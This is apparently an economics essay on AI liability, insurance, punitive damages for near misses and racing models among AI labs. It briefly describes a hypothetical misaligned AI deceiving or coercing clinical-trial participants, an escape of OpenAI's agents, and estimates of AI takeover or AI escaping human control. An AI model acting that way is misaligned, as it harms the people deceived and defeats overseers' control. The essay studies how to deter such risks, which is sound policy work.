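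This probably overstates what the law could make the company pay, for the reasons above and because victims would compete for the cash with other creditors, including the suppliers to whom Anthropic has promised $895 billion. Courts also seldom compensate purely financial losses, such as a restaurant's lost income during a lockdown, and these make up much of the cost of a pandemic. Five years ago, however, Anthropic could have paid almost nothing. As AI companies grow richer they have more to lose, so the threat of being sued should deter the leaders more than it deters small rivals trying to catch up.

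### Fines worth minutes of revenue

Two American states have passed safety laws for the companies that build the most advanced models, but the fines are small. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the current text of the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. PYMNTS reported that an earlier version allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million. California's SB 53, already in force, caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

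At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million, the largest fine for a first violation, about every eight minutes. By the previous section's estimate, a six-week lead is worth roughly $25 billion if the prize is $1 trillion, which is 25,000 times that fine. Even the fines in the earlier New York version would have cost Anthropic at most about four hours of revenue per violation.

Neither state fines a company for causing a disaster, so a company that had filed its documents and followed its own safety framework would owe no fine. The violations are failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident, and breaking the company's own framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure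 more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage.

The victims could still sue under other laws, which the act leaves in place, but it gives them no new right to sue, and the company could still argue that someone else was responsible. The published frameworks might help victims, because a company that breaks its own rules has already publicly named a precaution it considered reasonable, which is what they need to prove negligence. This gives a well-advised company a reason to promise less. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

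### What insurers will cover

Insurance could add to what a company is able to pay, but insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes. According to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, the market has no clear standard yet and most insurers' policies don't mention AI. That leaves each claim open to dispute. New exclusions may not end these disputes, because businesses now use AI for tasks such as writing advertisements and screening job applicants, and almost any loss might involve it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects fights over what the exclusions cover.

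These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI. The companies that build it have a similar problem on a larger scale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, and that insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic could easily afford the rest, since the whole settlement equaled about eight days' revenue.

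An uninsured AI company loses its own money in an accident until that money runs out, so a lack of insurance doesn't in itself make it less careful. But no insurer charges it in advance for the risk or inspects its work.

### Charging companies for near misses

Since no court can collect after the worst disasters, Weil wants courts to collect earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that points to a larger danger, the company would pay for the smaller harm and also for risking the larger one. The extra payment would be punitive damages, which courts now award on top of compensation when a defendant has behaved maliciously or recklessly.

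In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some of them fall ill. The system was misaligned, meaning it pursued something its makers didn't intend, and the company was lucky that the problem came to light with so little harm. If deploying the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the company should pay a millionth of the cost of extinction. At the $10 million regulators assign to a life, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion even without counting future generations, so the company would owe $80 billion.

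A formula divides this sum among the people who sue. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm that no court could compensate, here $80 billion. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm the company should have expected the system to do. If *C*ₜ is $10 million, a patient with a $1 million injury gets a tenth of *N*, or $8 billion, in punitive damages. Weil would direct part of the money to a safety fund.

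The last fraction adjusts for how closely an injury is related to the larger danger. The elasticity *E*ₚ measures how much the danger falls when a company takes precautions against that kind of injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve such injuries also halve the danger, and 0 if they leave the danger unchanged. *E*ₐ is the average elasticity across all compensable harms. Without this adjustment, a company could reduce its liability by preventing small accidents while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged.

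If the scheme worked, it would change a racing company's incentives more than any existing law does. A company might gain $25 billion by releasing a model six weeks early, but it would lose money overall if it expected to pay $80 billion for adding a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. A precaution that halved that chance would save the company $40 billion, even if it prevented no ordinary injuries.

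The most serious objection is that a catastrophe may come without a near miss. In a reply to a reader, Weil accepted that his plan wouldn't work well if companies expected warnings to be rare, and he wasn't sure that any politically realistic policy would do much about such risks. The formula makes up for rare warnings only by raising the award. If the trial had a 1 percent chance of injuring anyone, the expected compensable harm would be $100,000 instead of $10 million, and the punitive damages would come to $8 trillion. No AI company could pay that much, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

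Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in the clinical trial they are 8,000 times the compensation. Trout adds that juries would probably estimate the danger erratically, and that a company facing such an unclear threat might consider lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

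Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that any policy for reducing a risk depends on some estimate of its size. A regulator who requires a month of testing has also judged the danger, though perhaps not in writing. Weil suggests that experts test whether a system is capable of each route to catastrophe, and then how likely it would be to take that route. This answers the complaint about guesswork well, but it doesn't help with the missing warnings or the size of the awards. He concedes that courts are unlikely to make all the necessary changes themselves, so the plan probably needs legislation.

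### Compulsory insurance

A state could require AI companies to buy insurance before they train or release a powerful model. Weil supports this as a safeguard in case warnings are rare, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company that couldn't get an affordable policy would not be allowed to train or release the model.

Whether this makes companies more careful depends on what the insurer can see. Suppose the utility in the nuclear plant example must buy $1 billion of coverage at a price equal to the expected loss. If the insurer can check whether the operators were trained, it charges $20 million without the training and $10 million with it. The table shows the utility's yearly costs, including the $5 million for training.

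| Expected yearly cost to the utility, in millions of dollars | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 4 | 7 |
| Insurer can check the training | 20 | 15 |
| Insurer can't check the training | 20 | 25 |

The utility pays for the training only if the insurer can check it. If the insurer can't, compulsory insurance may make things worse, because the utility no longer risks even its own $200 million. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion about care in general. Even if the insurer can't check the training, the premium gives the utility a reason not to build the plant, and it would give an AI company a reason to train fewer dangerous models.

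It is hard to check how careful an AI company is, and critics of insurance have found cases in other industries where insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to adopt safety measures for show. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that a badly designed insurance requirement would fail in these ways. He recommends requiring coverage only for catastrophes, from a single specialised insurer that the AI companies might own together. Companies could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, but nuclear insurers do send engineers to inspect plants. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit could give an AI insurer similar information.

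*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) makes an argument that applies especially well to a race. Companies that see more danger hold back, so those at the front may be the ones that most underestimate it. Their leaders won't worry much about a lawsuit they never expect to face, but an insurance premium makes them pay now, based on someone else's estimate of the risk.

### The nuclear model

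Trout proposes copying the liability rules for nuclear power, which could also cause more harm than private companies could cover. The developer of an advanced AI model would be strictly liable for certain catastrophes, so nobody would have to prove that it was careless. It would also be exclusively liable, so victims wouldn't have to work out whether to sue the developer, a supplier or a business that used the model. In return, its liability would be capped. It would also have to carry insurance.

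Trout argues that the limit makes the risk insurable, because premiums would be prohibitive without one. But the public pays for everything above the limit. He suggests that raising it much above about $200 billion wouldn't make companies more careful, but $200 billion is only 1.25 percent of what Covid-19 cost the United States.

Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what companies can pay, so a legal limit well above that level, backed by insurance, would make them bear more than they do now. This was a strong reply in 2024, but the companies have since grown too large for a $200 billion limit. Anthropic was worth nearly nine times that on the day it listed, so such a limit might now protect its shareholders from losses they would otherwise bear. By Trout's reasoning the limit should be much higher, but it is doubtful that insurers could cover it.

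He also argues that a higher limit would mainly lead companies to do less rather than take more care. In most industries, this would be a good reason to keep the limit low. But in an AI race, doing less could mean training fewer models or training them later, which is what people who want to slow the race are asking for. How high to set the limit therefore depends on whether one thinks the companies are only careless or also going too fast.

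### The government as last insurer

For disasters that private insurance can't cover, Trout proposes that the government act as the insurer. Any company that trained a model above a certain size would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. If experts put the chance of a $16 trillion disaster at one in 10,000, the fee would be $1.6 billion, and a company that could show it had halved the risk would save $800 million.

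Governments have set such fees badly before. The United States charged nuclear plants for similar protection by multiplying their maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could not lower its fee by running its plant more carefully. Trout would instead ask a large group of experts, including some from the AI companies, to estimate the risks. Each expert would also predict the others' answers, and those whose answers proved more common than the group had predicted would earn a reward. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to be honest does best by answering honestly too. An AI company would still want a low fee, so the government could exclude a company's answers when setting that company's fee.

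Experts may still disagree about the risk even if a survey rewards honest answers. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, more than 2,500 AI experts gave a median probability of 5 percent that AI would cause an extinction-level event, and a tenth of them put it at 25 percent or more. If a single training run carried even a thousandth of that 5 percent, the fee for extinction alone would be $4 trillion, which would effectively ban the run. Someone who trusts the experts could argue that a ban is the right result, since the company would be imposing a $4 trillion risk on others. But governments are unlikely to charge such a fee based on a survey.

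Trout acknowledges another objection, that a government couldn't pay anyone after an extinction either. The company would still have a reason for caution, because it has already paid its fee whether or not anyone can collect on the policy. The fee works like Pigou's tax on polluters. Trout would spend the money on safety research, with larger public contributions for projects that several companies supported.

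### Making rivals, owners and managers pay

Friedman proposes that when one company can't pay for a catastrophe, all the other leading AI companies should have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, based on factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. American nuclear law already has a version of this rule. If the damage from an accident exceeds a reactor owner's own insurance, every other reactor owner has to contribute.

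The company that causes the catastrophe loses no more than before, because it still can't lose more than it owns. Its rivals lose more, which gives them a reason to watch it and share safety tools with it. They might also agree on common safety practices, perhaps with an exemption from antitrust law. A company that would have kept a safety discovery secret for commercial advantage would have to weigh that advantage against what an accident at a careless competitor might cost it.

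Competitors can discipline one another, as nuclear operators have done through an institute that inspects their plants and shares good practice. According to Trout, the institute once got a utility's top executives fired by sending the warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the government regulator. Nuclear operators have less to fear than AI companies from showing rivals their work, because a reactor's safety procedures aren't what attracts its customers.

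A company might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would pay part of the bill. Friedman would therefore make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. He worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of a major safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous foreign rival buy its assets, so he would allow exceptions. He also points out that under present law companies already take risks at the expense of people who, unlike the rivals, have no power to stop them.

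Even so, the industry's combined wealth isn't large enough to cover such a disaster. Weil estimates that joint liability would increase the amount victims could recover by less than a factor of ten. In the invented example from the first section, the five firms together are worth only a tenth of the disaster's cost, and the disaster wipes them all out anyway. Tan calculates how much liability would be needed to stop companies from racing, but the calculation is useful only if somebody can pay that amount.

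Shavell discusses making a company's owners liable for the harm it causes. If courts could ignore limited liability, victims of an accident at xAI might be able to collect from SpaceX. This works best when the owner has money and enough control to insist on more safety, and small shareholders usually have neither. He also mentions criminal penalties, since a manager who doesn't fear for the company's money may still fear prison. Criminal penalties are among the few legal threats that don't depend on how much a company can pay, though a prosecutor would have to prove who was at fault.

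Safety regulation is another way around the lack of money, because it requires precautions before anything goes wrong. But Shavell notes that a company that follows every rule doesn't pay for the danger that remains, so it may still do too much of a dangerous activity. An AI company could pass every required test and still train its next model sooner than it would if it bore the remaining risk itself.

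### Would liability help foreign rivals?

A company subject to strict laws at home might lose ground to a foreign competitor that isn't. Anthropic told investors that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, and AI companies often say the same about regulation.

The effect depends partly on where the law applies. New York's act covers any model that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, so a Chinese company that sells its model there has to follow the same rules as Anthropic. Liability can work similarly, with every company that sells in a country answering to its courts. Such rules put domestic companies at little disadvantage in their home market. A company could avoid a fee on each training run, however, by training its models abroad. Collecting damages is also harder when the company has no assets in the country, or when it has given its model away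 for anyone to download.

If an AI company needed $200 billion of insurance and had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of using all of it, a fair premium would be $200 million. That is 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, and would hardly decide a race with China. A one-in-100 chance would make the premium $2 billion, or about 3 percent. Real insurers would charge more because the risk is so uncertain, but still far less than the company spends on computing. But an American company that had to pay Weil's $80 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, while its Chinese rival paid nothing, would have good reason to complain.

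Insurance might even help companies win customers. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that a healthy insurance market would speed up the use of AI, because businesses hesitate to adopt a technology if nobody will insure its accidents. If he is right, a country that made its AI companies insurable could gain customers for them abroad. This argument works for ordinary accidents, which customers worry about when they choose a product. But a customer has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to cause a global catastrophe, since the catastrophe would harm the customer whichever model caused it.

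## How much faster do companies go because they bear only part of the risk?

The law can make a company pay for only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe it causes, so a company choosing its speed will ignore most of the loss. Nobody has observed the same companies developing AI while bearing the whole risk, so economists use models to estimate how much speed this adds. In Gan's model of November 2026, three competing labs take 18 months to complete a stretch of development that would take 69 months under a common rule. They go faster because each lab ignores the losses a catastrophe would cause its rivals, and because each wants to beat them to the prize.

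### What a month of delay is worth

Gan models the takeoff period, which begins when AI can do all the engineering work in AI research and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. During this period, a lab divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research (work that makes its models stronger). At full speed, it uses 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the remaining 45 percent for customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent, so a lab changes its speed only by changing the capability share.

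A large cut in that share slows a lab only a little. A lab that cuts it from 50 percent to 25 percent finishes in about 22 months instead of 18. One reason is that the lab's total compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more chips to work with later. Another is that research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the pace.

In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research lowers the danger at every later level of capability by 64 percent, which outweighs the danger of keeping each model in use for longer. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, which is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the hazard added up over the whole takeoff. If labs put a share *x* of their compute into capability research, the value of a month is

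*V*(*x*) = *H*′(*x*) / *τ*(*x*),

where *H*′(*x*) is the hazard that a little more research adds and *τ*(*x*) is the time it saves. At full speed, one more percentage point of research adds about 0.92 percent of hazard and saves about a ninth of a month. A whole month is therefore worth about nine times 0.92 percent, or 8.3 percent.

In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if labs go at full speed. If every lab took one more month, the chance would fall to about 73 percent. Each further month reduces the hazard by less than the one before, so *V* falls as labs slow down.

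### When a racing lab stops slowing down

Each lab in the model chooses its research share to maximise

*U* = *e*^(−*H*) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *Πp*).

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, where *H* is the combined hazard from all the labs. The second factor is a discount for waiting *T* months at a monthly rate *r*. The term in brackets is what a surviving lab can expect to own, which is its ordinary business *B*, plus the prize *Π* multiplied by its chance *p* of winning.

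Suppose each lab's business is worth $1 trillion and the prize is $3 trillion. The dollar amounts are invented, but the ratio is Gan's. If three labs are evenly matched, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, and so an expected stake of $2 trillion.

A lab that takes an extra month on its own loses $55 billion. Of this, $5 billion, or 0.25 percent of its stake, comes from the wait itself, because Gan assumes a discount rate of 3 percent a year. The other $50 billion, or 2.5 percent of its stake, comes from falling a month behind. Gan's contest sensitivity, *κ*, is 0.075, so each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and falling a month behind lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points.

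In return, the lab gets a little more safety. If all three labs waited the month, the combined hazard would fall by *V*. If one lab waits alone, the hazard falls by only a third of *V*, because the other two are as dangerous as before. The lab will wait only if *V*/3 of its $2 trillion is at least $55 billion, so *V* must be at least 8.25 percent.

With *N* labs, the same comparison is

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κπ*(*N* − 1)/*N*,

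where *π* is the prize as a share of everything the labs have at stake, here $3 trillion out of $6 trillion, or one half. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the point at which a racing lab stops slowing down:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so the hazard falls by the full *V* and no lab gains on another. The labs lose only through discounting, so they would agree to keep delaying until *V* = *r*, or 0.25 percent. A racing lab would need a reduction in hazard 33 times as large to delay by a month.

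Gan divides the racing lab's 8.25 percent into 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. The externality's full effect is larger than 0.50, because most of the contest's part also depends on it. The lab loses only 2.5 percent of its stake by falling a month behind, but the figure becomes 7.5 percent because the lab weighs that loss against only a third of the safety benefit.

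### Eighteen months or 69

Gan separates the two causes by removing them from the race one at a time. Without the hazard externality, a lab still wants the prize, but it counts the harm its speed does to all three labs. Without the contest, a lottery awards the prize, so speed doesn't improve a lab's chances, but each lab still counts only its own loss.

| | Labs slow down until *V* falls to | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
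|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for finishing dates.)

If labs are competing for a prize, ignoring their rivals' losses makes them finish 19 months sooner and adds 42 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If they aren't competing for one, ignoring those losses makes them finish 14 months sooner but adds only 6 points. The added risk is far greater in a race because ignoring rivals' losses multiplies every private reason to hurry, and the prize is a strong reason.

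For the same reason, the two causes have no fixed shares. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 points. If Gan removes the contest first, that alone achieves 91 percent of the reduction. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only the remaining 39 percent. Averaging the two orders attributes 65 percent to the contest and 35 percent to the externality. Quoting only the 91 percent suggests that bearing part of the risk hardly matters, which the second row of the table contradicts.

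The shares also depend on how dangerous AI is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the probability the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A month is then worth only 1.7 percent at full speed, and a common rule lowers the risk from 25 percent to about 4 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if Gan removes it second. Its average share is 44 percent, so the hazard externality accounts for more of the reduction.

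If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, three labs would go at least as fast as in the baseline race even without a prize, because they are slightly impatient and each ignores the others' losses. At 10 percent, for example, a month is worth 0.63 percent, which is less than the 0.75 percent the labs would demand without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent for comparable outcomes, although Gan expects the chance in a full-speed takeoff to be higher than these general estimates.

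The externality explains more of the race when AI is less dangerous. If the danger is 75 percent, even a lab that cares only about itself has a strong reason to slow down, so it takes a large prize to explain why it doesn't.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

Gan assumed that competing labs take 18 months, then chose the contest sensitivity that makes this speed their best choice. The calculation therefore shows how much a head start would have to matter for well-informed, selfish labs to race that fast towards a 75 percent chance of ruin, but not whether it matters that much. With half the sensitivity, the labs take 29 months and the risk is 49 percent. With twice the sensitivity, they put all the compute they can into research, finish in less than 15 months and face a risk of 81 percent.

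The companies' history suggests a fairly low sensitivity so far, since Google and Anthropic both came from behind. Recursive self-improvement could raise it by making leads grow. A simpler explanation for a fast race is that the people running the labs think the danger is much lower than 75 percent. Trout points out that the companies at the front may be those that most underestimate the danger. In Gan's model, all the labs know the true risk, so someone using it to explain a fast race would attribute the effect of underestimating the danger to the prize.

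The danger figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. It gives an 18-month takeoff, a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover and a reduction to 40 percent under strict regulation, all "for the sake of example". The organisation says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would achieve the same reduction as strict regulation, and uses this to work out how quickly safety research lowers the danger. The large value of a month and most of the gap between 75 percent and 6 percent therefore depend on the illustrative 40 percent figure.

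Gan varies the assumptions. A takeoff that lasts 36 months at full speed would last 84 under a common rule, with a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. If Gan holds the contest sensitivity fixed and shortens the takeoff to nine months, the labs race as fast as they can. Each month at a given level of capability is then more dangerous, so a lab reduces its exposure more by going faster. These checks make the direction of the result fairly convincing, but the figure of 69 months is still not a forecast.

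A sensible rule would probably need less than the 69 months, because each lab in the model chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff. A lab at full speed spends about 15 months on the first half of Gan's capability scale and three on the second, but the second half carries three quarters of the danger. A rule that slowed labs mainly near the end could therefore avoid much of the danger with less delay. The AI Futures Project likewise objects that fixed limits on research compute add most of their extra time early on, when it is less useful. Even with a fixed share, a delay of no more than a year can lower the risk from 75 percent to 47 percent.

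Gan also assumes that total compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the labs do. Over 69 months it would grow nearly 3,000-fold, while the labs put 0.06 percent of it into better models. Investors would surely build fewer data centres if they expected so little progress, and the takeoff would then take even longer. The model also leaves out revenue. Its labs care about what they will own at the end, not what customers pay them along the way. A real lab that moved chips from research to customers would earn more at first, so slowing down would cost it less than in the model, but it would lose some of that income if its rivals' models improved faster.

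### What one careful lab achieves

A rule for all labs is hard to get, so it matters how much a lab can do alone. Gan fixes one lab's research share and lets the other two respond.

| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab is careful | Risk if all three follow the same limit | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
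| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, or 27 percent of the reduction if the same limit bound all three. But by Gan's formulas, that lab's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred. Its two rivals share nearly all the remaining chance of winning and also benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe.

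The rivals slow down somewhat because they have more to lose. Once the careful lab is almost out of the contest, each rival has nearly an even chance of the prize, so its expected stake is larger and a month's lead increases that stake by a smaller fraction. In the baseline, rivals hardly respond until the careful lab's restraint is large. If the prize were smaller compared with the labs' ordinary business, they would respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

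Anthropic's six-week delay is a small restraint by this standard. If such a delay came during Gan's takeoff period, it would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 74 percent. If all three labs waited six weeks, the chance would fall to just under 72 percent. The calculation is rough, because Anthropic postponed one stage of training, while a lab in the model slows its research throughout. It also leaves out anything Anthropic gains by setting an example.

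Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that one firm's example can influence others. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to slower and safer development leads its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. This can leave every firm better off. But the firm would have to make its commitment hard to reverse, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when its rivals raced ahead.

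*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, gives a much bleaker answer. In its model, a catastrophe happens if any player crosses an unknown threshold, so the risk depends only on the most reckless player's choice. A lab that holds back while another doesn't lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the risk. Whether one careful lab achieves nothing or a quarter of what a common rule would depends on whether the labs' risks add up. They do if the danger is an accident that could happen at any lab, like the escape of OpenAI's agents. They hardly do if the question is whether anyone can control AI above a certain level of capability, because a single lab that reaches that level would determine the outcome for everyone.

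All three models explain why companies ask governments for rules while they race. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies needn't be public-minded to call for such rules, because a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to give up safety. Gan's labs would vote for the common rule out of self-interest alone, but they would also break it if they could, because at the slower pace another month is worth only 0.25 percent to the group, while a single lab demands more than 8 percent.

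### Publishing every discovery

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows labs to the pace of the common rule: every lab must publish each discovery about capabilities immediately. All the labs would then work from the same knowledge and reach each level of capability on the same day. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would no longer reward speed.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. In an ordinary race, a lab that slows down bears the whole loss from its own delay but gets only a third of the safety it would get if all three labs slowed. When the labs share discoveries, the same cut in effort delays all three by a third as much. The lab's loss and its safety benefit are then both a third of what they would be if every lab slowed by the full amount, so it chooses as the industry as a whole would and stops at *V* = *r*.

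Publication would work less well in practice than in Gan's model. Even a short lag gives the lab that made a discovery a head start, and labs would be tempted to keep their best work private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also read everything. The model treats the danger as misalignment, so it also leaves out terrorists and other criminals who might use what the labs publish. For some capabilities, such as designing viruses, the harm from misuse could easily outweigh the benefit of a slower race.

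A partial version may be more practical. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government require companies to spend perhaps a quarter of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results. Regulators struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but publication makes the distinction less important because a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers, leaving at most 5 percent for private capability research. In Gan's model, limiting every company to 5 percent lowers the risk to 40 percent, even without the additional safety research.

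Openness about capabilities might also support a common rule. Gan mentions a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

### The White House Accord in the model

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from a month's lead as before.

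The Accord could still make the race safer if its audits led labs to do more safety research. Gan calculates that if every lab raised its safety share from 5 percent to 25 percent of compute, the risk would fall from 75 percent to 54 percent. It would fall further if the labs kept their old speed. But when AI is safer, a month of delay prevents less harm, so the labs race faster and put all of their remaining compute into capability research. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4 percent.

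Gan gets a similar result when safety research becomes more productive. If labs learn a quarter more from each month of research, the risk at their old speed falls from 75 percent to 63 percent. The labs then speed up, which raises the risk to 66 percent. In the cases with more productive research, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

Gan's conclusion about speed is sound, but it may make the Accord seem less useful than it could be. A fivefold increase in safety research would lower the risk by 21 points, a larger reduction than a single lab achieves by almost stopping. The Accord's weakness is that it doesn't require any particular amount of safety research. Gan doesn't measure how well the audits would catch dangerous behaviour.

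### Do more companies make the race faster?

In Gan's model, each additional lab makes every lab less willing to wait, because there is one more rival to take the prize from and each lab accounts for a smaller part of the total danger.

| Number of labs | Labs slow down until *V* falls to | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
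| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

To isolate the effect on incentives, Gan assumes here that four labs together are no more dangerous than two at the same speed. If each lab instead adds its own danger, competitive pressure is greatest with three labs and then eases, so labs may slow down a little as more join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because something can go wrong in more places.

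Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of these resources, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

They also find that a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain from it only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, AGI is so dangerous that even the winner expects to lose, but firms race anyway. As an invented example, suppose the winner gains $1 trillion if all goes well and every firm loses $1 trillion in a disaster. If two firms race and the risk of disaster is 30 percent, the winner's expected gain is $400 billion. If five firms race and the risk is 60 percent, the winner's expected loss is $200 billion. But a firm that lets a rival win at the same risk has an expected loss of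 $600 billion, so it still prefers to win.

The critical market size also determines whether giving firms more resources makes AI safer. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical size they also lower the risk of disaster, because firms spend enough of the increase on safety, but above it they raise the risk. A limit on computer chips could therefore raise the risk in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda suggested to UChicago Harris that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. In the model, a cautious government project could also offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. Nobody has estimated the critical size for the real industry, so governments can't use the result to judge whether chip limits would help today.

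Polborn found the opposite a year earlier, that players take the most risk when there are only two of them, at least if they value winning much less than survival. Suppose one of two equal players makes its technology 10 percent more competitive. Its chance of winning rises by 2.4 points, from 50 to 52.4 percent. With five equal players, the same step raises it by only 1.6 points, from 20 to 21.6 percent. The player runs the same additional risk of ruin in both cases but gains less from it when there are more rivals.

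The models give different results because they make different assumptions about how much danger an extra player adds. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than the rest raises the risk for everyone by the full amount, however many others there are. In the main version of Gan's, each lab contributes a smaller fraction of the danger as the number of labs grows. A government that broke up a large AI company to encourage competition, or merged several to reduce it, would be relying on one of these assumptions. In a real industry, accidents probably add up across labs, which favours having fewer labs, but this argument does not account for the political danger of giving one company so much power.

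### Losses outside the labs

Gan's common rule is based only on the labs' interests. In the invented example of five firms, the firms would ignore 90 percent of the harm even if they agreed perfectly. If delay did not harm the rest of the world, the ideal timeline would be longer than Gan's 69 months, and the effect of bearing only part of the risk would be correspondingly larger.

But outsiders also lose something when a company delays. A company receives only part of the benefit of its technology, which can lead it to release too late, and bears only part of the harm, which can lead it to release too early. These two errors can cancel, and Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out when they do in *AI Safety and Competition*. A monopolist releases its AI system at the right time if the harm to others, divided by the harm the company bears, equals the benefit to customers divided by the company's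 profit. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the company can leave $3 of harm to others for every $1 it bears and still release at the right time.

If a firm loses $1 trillion in a $50 trillion disaster, others lose $49 for every $1 the firm loses. Its customers would have to gain $49 for every $1 of its profit to balance this. A cure for a common disease might be worth that much to the public, but many uses of AI surely aren't. Competition also pushes firms to release too early, even when the two ratios match.

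Choi and colleagues also find cases in which competitors release their systems too late. Each firm waits for a rival to go first, so that it can see whether the technology is safe without taking the risk itself. This result depends on firms being able to withdraw an unsafe system after release. Such delays could easily happen with self-driving cars, but the finding gives little reason to expect them with an AI system that could escape human control.

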